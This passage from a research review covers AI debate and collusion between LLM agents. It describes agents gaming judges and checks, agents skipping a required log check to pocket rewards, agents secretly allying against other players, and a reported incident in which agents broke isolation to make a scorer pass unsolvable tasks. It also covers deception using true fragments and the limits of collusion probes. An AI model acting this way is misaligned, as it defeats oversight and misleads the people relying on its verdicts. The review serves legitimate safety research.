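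Choosing the most persuasive critiques made almost no difference to accuracy. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Judge's score | No critique | Typical critique | Strongest of ten critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Correct solution | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Without a critique, the judge prefers the wrong solution. A typical critique reverses that preference, and a stronger one lowers both solutions' scores without reversing it again. In a comment on the results, a researcher found that most of the benefit of using more critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over them. Picking the strongest critique added little, except in programming debates with a reply.

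Arcadia Alignment's sample was too small to detect modest gains from stronger critics, so it doesn't claim that they are useless. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques did seem to help by finding counterexamples.

In one of those examples, the critique that persuaded the judge was itself partly wrong. A program was meant to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point in a small network. For three points in a row, starting from the middle, it gave six. A weak critique also gave six and missed the error. A stronger critique gave four, and the judge's confidence in the program dropped from 59% to zero. The correct number is five, because it takes one step to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other. The stronger critique had found a case where the program failed, but had miscalculated the answer. Selecting critiques that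 persuade the judge can therefore reward a lucky mistake as readily as a correct refutation.

### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments differed in their tasks, their models and how hard the debaters tried to win.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Programming, puzzles and proofs |
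| How the debaters improved | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-N selection |
| Length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words | One to three paragraphs |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose and stayed high | Rose | Usually rose with a critic |
| Main problem | Critics needed strict limits | Critics fooled the judge | Stronger critics added little |

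Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. Qwen could already solve most of MATH, so the researchers had to shorten its reasoning to leave room for improvement. If most solutions are correct, a critic will find few real mistakes to practise on, and false objections will make up more of what it learns. DeepMind's problems left both debaters more room to improve.

Critique length may matter at least as much. The Qwen critic could write several times as much as Bob, and it behaved as Bob did in the runs without word limits. A small judge such as Llama 3.1 8B may also be easier to intimidate than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The experiments differed in too many ways to show which explanation is right. Running DeepMind's setup with 550-word critiques, or the Qwen setup with 100-word ones, would be a simple way to test the effect of length.

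Results conflict more sharply on whether the critic needs training at all. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, training with a fixed critic did no better than training without one, and sometimes did worse, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the model it critiques. Arcadia Alignment, however, found that a fixed critic worked about as well as a stronger one.

Best-of-N selection may understate the need for a critic that keeps learning. It chooses among solutions from an ordinary model, which doesn't learn from one problem to the next how to fool the judge. During training, a solver that discovers a trick on one problem can reuse it on others. Kenton and colleagues found that hacking the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, probably because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem. Hacking developed faster when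 they trained on only a fifth of the problems. A fixed critic might cope with ordinary solutions but fail against a solver that had spent weeks learning what the critic overlooks.

All three experiments used a simple exchange between a solver and a critic instead of the more elaborate protocols with formal guarantees. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on prover-estimator debate and studied how incentives can go wrong in practice, even when the rewards closely follow the theory.

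None of these experiments started with debaters inclined to cooperate with each other. Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge, so debate gives an accurate reward only if both sides are trying to win. They plan to start training before the models are misaligned enough to collude, and to make collusion unrewarding at every step after that.

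## Experiments on collusion between AI agents

A search found no experiments designed to test collusion in a zero-sum debate. The closest was the run in which Kenton and colleagues told Bob to defend Alice's mistakes, but he learned to attack her instead. Researchers have seen AI agents collude in other settings, where colluding could increase the agents' rewards.

### Approving work without reading it

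*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reused the setup and describes it as follows. Alice and Bob go through ten episodes together. In each one, they do separate tasks, such as analysing a piece of code, then exchange messages and decide whether to accept each other's work. Alice may accept Bob's work only if she has received the complete log of what he did. But a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and Bob's messages in an episode can carry only about 1,000 in total. Alice therefore never receives the complete log, and the rule requires her to reject his work.

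The reward encourages the opposite. Each correct verdict adds 10 points, and both agents receive the total. Bob's work is usually correct. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models, solved about 87% of its tasks. At that rate, Alice adds 8.7 points on average if she accepts his work unread, but only 1.3 if she rejects it. If both agents solve 87% of their tasks, the expected rewards are as follows.

| | Bob accepts | Bob rejects |
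|---|---|---|
| Alice accepts | 17.4 each | 10.0 each |
| Alice rejects | 10.0 each | 2.6 each |

Across ten models, both agents accepted in the same episode at least once in 93.6% of runs. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that they did so in 66% of all episodes, and that it became their normal practice in 79% of runs. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues rescored, the rate ranged from 14% of episodes for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Differences in how much the models stood to gain can't alone explain this spread, because Gemma solved 86% of its tasks and so had nearly as much to gain as Qwen, which colluded in 68% of episodes.

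According to Rzeczpospolita, the agents came to accept without the log in three ways. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents usually negotiated openly and agreed that they would both accept. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent typically risked accepting first, and the other followed once it saw the bonus. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents most often reached the same conclusion without discussing it. Of 100 Qwen agents, 98 wrote a private note loosening the rule before they first accepted without the log.

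"Collusion" slightly overstates what happens here. The table shows that Alice gains 7.4 points by accepting whatever Bob does, so she doesn't need a pact with him, and he has no reason to break one. The experiment shows agents abandoning a check that lowers their reward. Colluding debaters would have to keep a bargain that either could gain by breaking, which the experiment doesn't show.

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, Bob lowers his own chance of winning if he doesn't point out Alice's mistake. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters gain a reason to collaborate once their rewards stop being zero-sum, and the two sets of experiments fit that warning. Agents that shared a reward learned to break a rule together, although they had been told to follow it. Kenton and colleagues' debaters were told to cooperate, but their rewards were opposed and they learned to compete. The comparison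 is loose, because the agents with a shared reward learned from feedback in their memory, while the debaters learned through changes to their parameters.

Making the agents rivals wouldn't necessarily have fixed the rule, either. If Alice's reward were the points for her own verdict minus the points for Bob's, the two agents' rewards would add up to zero, but accepting unread work would still earn her 7.4 points more than rejecting it. Debate protects against this by making the critic lose when the judge approves the answer it is criticising.

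Rzeczpospolita reports that collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero when the researchers changed the reward so that agents earned it simply for accepting, although breaking the rule now earned them even more. According to the newspaper, the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as serving the higher goal of accurate verdicts. The result covers only one model, and the account is second-hand. If it is right, telling an untrained model that its rewards oppose another's may not be enough to make it behave like an opponent.

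### Paying for evidence

An obvious remedy is to punish agents for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues work out how large the punishment would have to be. Let a correct verdict earn 1 point, a wrong rejection cost 1 point, and a wrong acceptance cost 1 + *λ*. If Bob's work is right with probability *p*, accepting it unread earns *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + *λ*) on average, and rejecting it earns (1 − *p*) − *p*. Accepting pays better whenever

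*λ* < (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

The more accurate the agents are, the larger the extra penalty needed to make them check each other. It has to exceed about 11 points at 87% accuracy and 196 points at 99%.

Luo and colleagues therefore rewarded agents during training for basing their verdicts on evidence. Without the log, an agent lost a point for accepting the work and got zero for rejecting it, whether or not the work was correct. With the log, it gained a point for a right verdict and lost a point for a wrong one. They trained Qwen on 192 interactions of six episodes each, and also rewarded it for its own tasks so that it wouldn't get worse at them. On new ten-episode sequences, the collusion rate dropped from 65% to 1%, while task success barely changed (87.0% to 86.5%).

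When the log arrived, the trained agents accepted 92.3% of the time, about as often as before, so they hadn't learned to reject everything. They also mostly followed the rule even when their partner was still breaking it. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position.

This worked because software could check whether the log had arrived. In a debate, software could check that a quotation is genuine or that an input makes a program crash, but it couldn't check whether an objection to a research plan is good. Developers who gave a debater a bonus for evidence would also have to subtract the same amount from the opponent's reward to keep the total fixed.

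### Habits that outlast the reward

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what happens when agents no longer have a reason to collude. He used a shorter version of the same game and three models, two of them newer than those in the original study. Once a pair of agents had accepted each other's work twice, he saved their history and continued the game from that point under different conditions, using 15 histories per model. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

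| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both memories are empty | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded. The reward was needed to start the habit but not to keep it going.

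Replacing one agent in a colluding pair helped only partly. Without a reward, the new agent never accepted unread work, but the old agent still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. With the reward still in place, Gemini pairs that kept one colluder returned to colluding in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. Giving the agents the complete logs was the most reliable fix. The same agents then read the logs and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

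These rates may overstate how persistent the habit is, because Cahyono selected pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. Still, they complicate the argument that memory doesn't matter in a zero-sum game, because that argument is about optimal play, and an agent that keeps doing what used to be rewarded isn't playing optimally. Debaters that start each debate with an empty memory can't form a habit this way, though training could still build one into their parameters. If developers wanted to use two agents as debaters after a long shared project, wiping their memories first would be a simple precaution.

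### Competitors who form alliances

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested agents that were actually competing. One of its two games was Liar's Bar, a four-player bluffing game in which players put cards face down and say what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. The researchers offered agents a private channel to one other player, or private hints for two partners not to challenge each other's bluffs. They described both offers as unfair to the remaining players.

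Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time, but often accepted when the researchers described the same tools neutrally. Accepting didn't always produce an alliance, because the chosen partner also had to agree. GPT-4.1 formed an alliance after only 3% of its offers of hints, largely because it kept inviting Claude. When four smaller models played with the tools, the allies coordinated against the other players and took a lasting lead in points.

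A player who lets a partner's bluff pass is doing what a colluding debater would do, but in a game with more than two players, the partners can take points from the others. If four equal players compete for one point, each expects 0.25. If Alice and Bob protect each other and raise their joint share to 0.6, each of them expects 0.3, and the other two drop to 0.2 each. Two debaters can't both gain this way because there is nobody else to take points from. This is a reason to be cautious about adding a third or fourth debater, since any two of them could then gain by protecting each other, even though the total is still fixed.

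Sellers in a market can also collude against a third party, the buyers. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat to form cartels in simulated auctions, though no prompt suggested it. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* examines how communication, the choice of model and outside pressure affect seller collusion.

Agents have also worked together to try to get around a check when they weren't in an experiment on collusion. Luo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Investigators found that the agents were trying to get the evaluation's scorer to pass tasks that couldn't be solved. These agents shared a goal, so the incident is better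 evidence of how readily agents find ways to cooperate than of what opponents would do.

### Reading the agents' activations

Agents that collude may leave no sign of it in what they write. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, looked for signs in the agents' activations. They ran 50 committee scenarios in which four agents vote between two options. Each scenario ran twice, once with honest agents and once with some agents told to steer the vote secretly. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that scores how much an agent's activations resemble a colluder's. One way to combine the scores is to flag the group if the highest score is unusually high. Another is to compare the two highest scores with the other two.

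The probes' accuracy is given as AUROC, the chance that a random collusive run scores higher than a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The probes worked on new kinds of scenario, such as sabotaged code reviews, without further training. In a card game, AI monitors couldn't tell colluding groups from honest ones by reading the transcripts, but the best probe method for each of the four models scored 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given examples from the probes' training data, caught 11 of the 20 collusive games by reading the text.

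Those scores are for whichever method turned out best, and no single method was best in every case, so a developer facing a new kind of collusion wouldn't know which one to trust. The bigger limitation is that the researchers had told the agents to collude. The probes transferred only partially to agents that had started colluding without instructions. Reading transcripts may not catch what the probes miss, since in one of these environments the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

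Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, developed a detector that needs no labelled examples of collusion. On the committee scenarios, it keeps 85% of the probes' advantage over guessing, so it would score about 0.84 where a probe scored 0.90. It can usually divide the four agents into the right two pairs, but it can't identify which pair is colluding.

Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, points out that the method requires monitoring both colluders, which is difficult when different organisations run them. This would be easier in debate, because a developer training debaters controls both. But if both debaters are colluding, the debate contains no honest agent to compare them with. A probe may also flag a debater assigned a wrong answer as deceptive, even if it is competing as hard as it can. Developers would probably have to train probes on debates to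 distinguish debaters that shield their opponents from those that mislead the judge to win.

If collusion is rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one debate in 1,000 is collusive, and a detector catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In 100,000 debates, it would flag 99 collusive ones and 999 others, so only about 9% of the flagged debates would be collusive. That is good enough for choosing which debates to inspect, but not for punishing debaters automatically.

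*Colosseum* (2026) recommends judging collusion by what agents do and how much it harms the original task, because agents may discuss colluding but never act on it. Researchers could test for collusion in debate this way by planting flaws and seeing whether the debaters point them out.

### Misleading a reader with true fragments

In *Lying with Truths* (2026), by Hu and colleagues, agents colluded openly by showing another AI model pieces of evidence that were each true but together suggested something false. Across 14 families of models, they succeeded in up to 74.4% of attempts with proprietary models and 70.6% with open-weight ones. Models with stronger reasoning were easier to mislead. Downstream judges also accepted the false beliefs more than 60% of the time.

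This is selective evidence presented by several sources, and a smarter judge may not protect against it. Each fragment is true and the reader connects them itself, so checking them one by one finds no errors. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) therefore separates three questions: whether each fragment is true, whether the fragments together support the conclusion, and whether the reader accepts it.

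An opponent rewarded for supplying missing context might well have prevented some of these deceptions, because it would gain by correcting a reader who leaned towards a false conclusion. But it would have to know the missing facts, and the reader would have to give them enough weight. If it found them 70% of the time, and they changed the reader's mind in 80% of those cases, it would undo 56% of the deceptions. A deception success rate of 74% would then fall to about 33%.

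There is little evidence on what the real figures would be. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, both sides had the whole story, but the opponent couldn't respond to the manipulation. A direct test would repeat Hu and colleagues' experiment with an opponent who is rewarded whenever the reader rejects the suggested conclusion. The test would need to include true conclusions as well as false ones, because the opponent would also be rewarded for talking the reader out of a true one.

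The debate would also need an opponent that doesn't share the group's aim, since one that did would be another source of misleading fragments. The opponent's reward would cover only the question under debate, so it would have no reason to correct a false belief about anything else, which is the gap that Holland and colleagues study.
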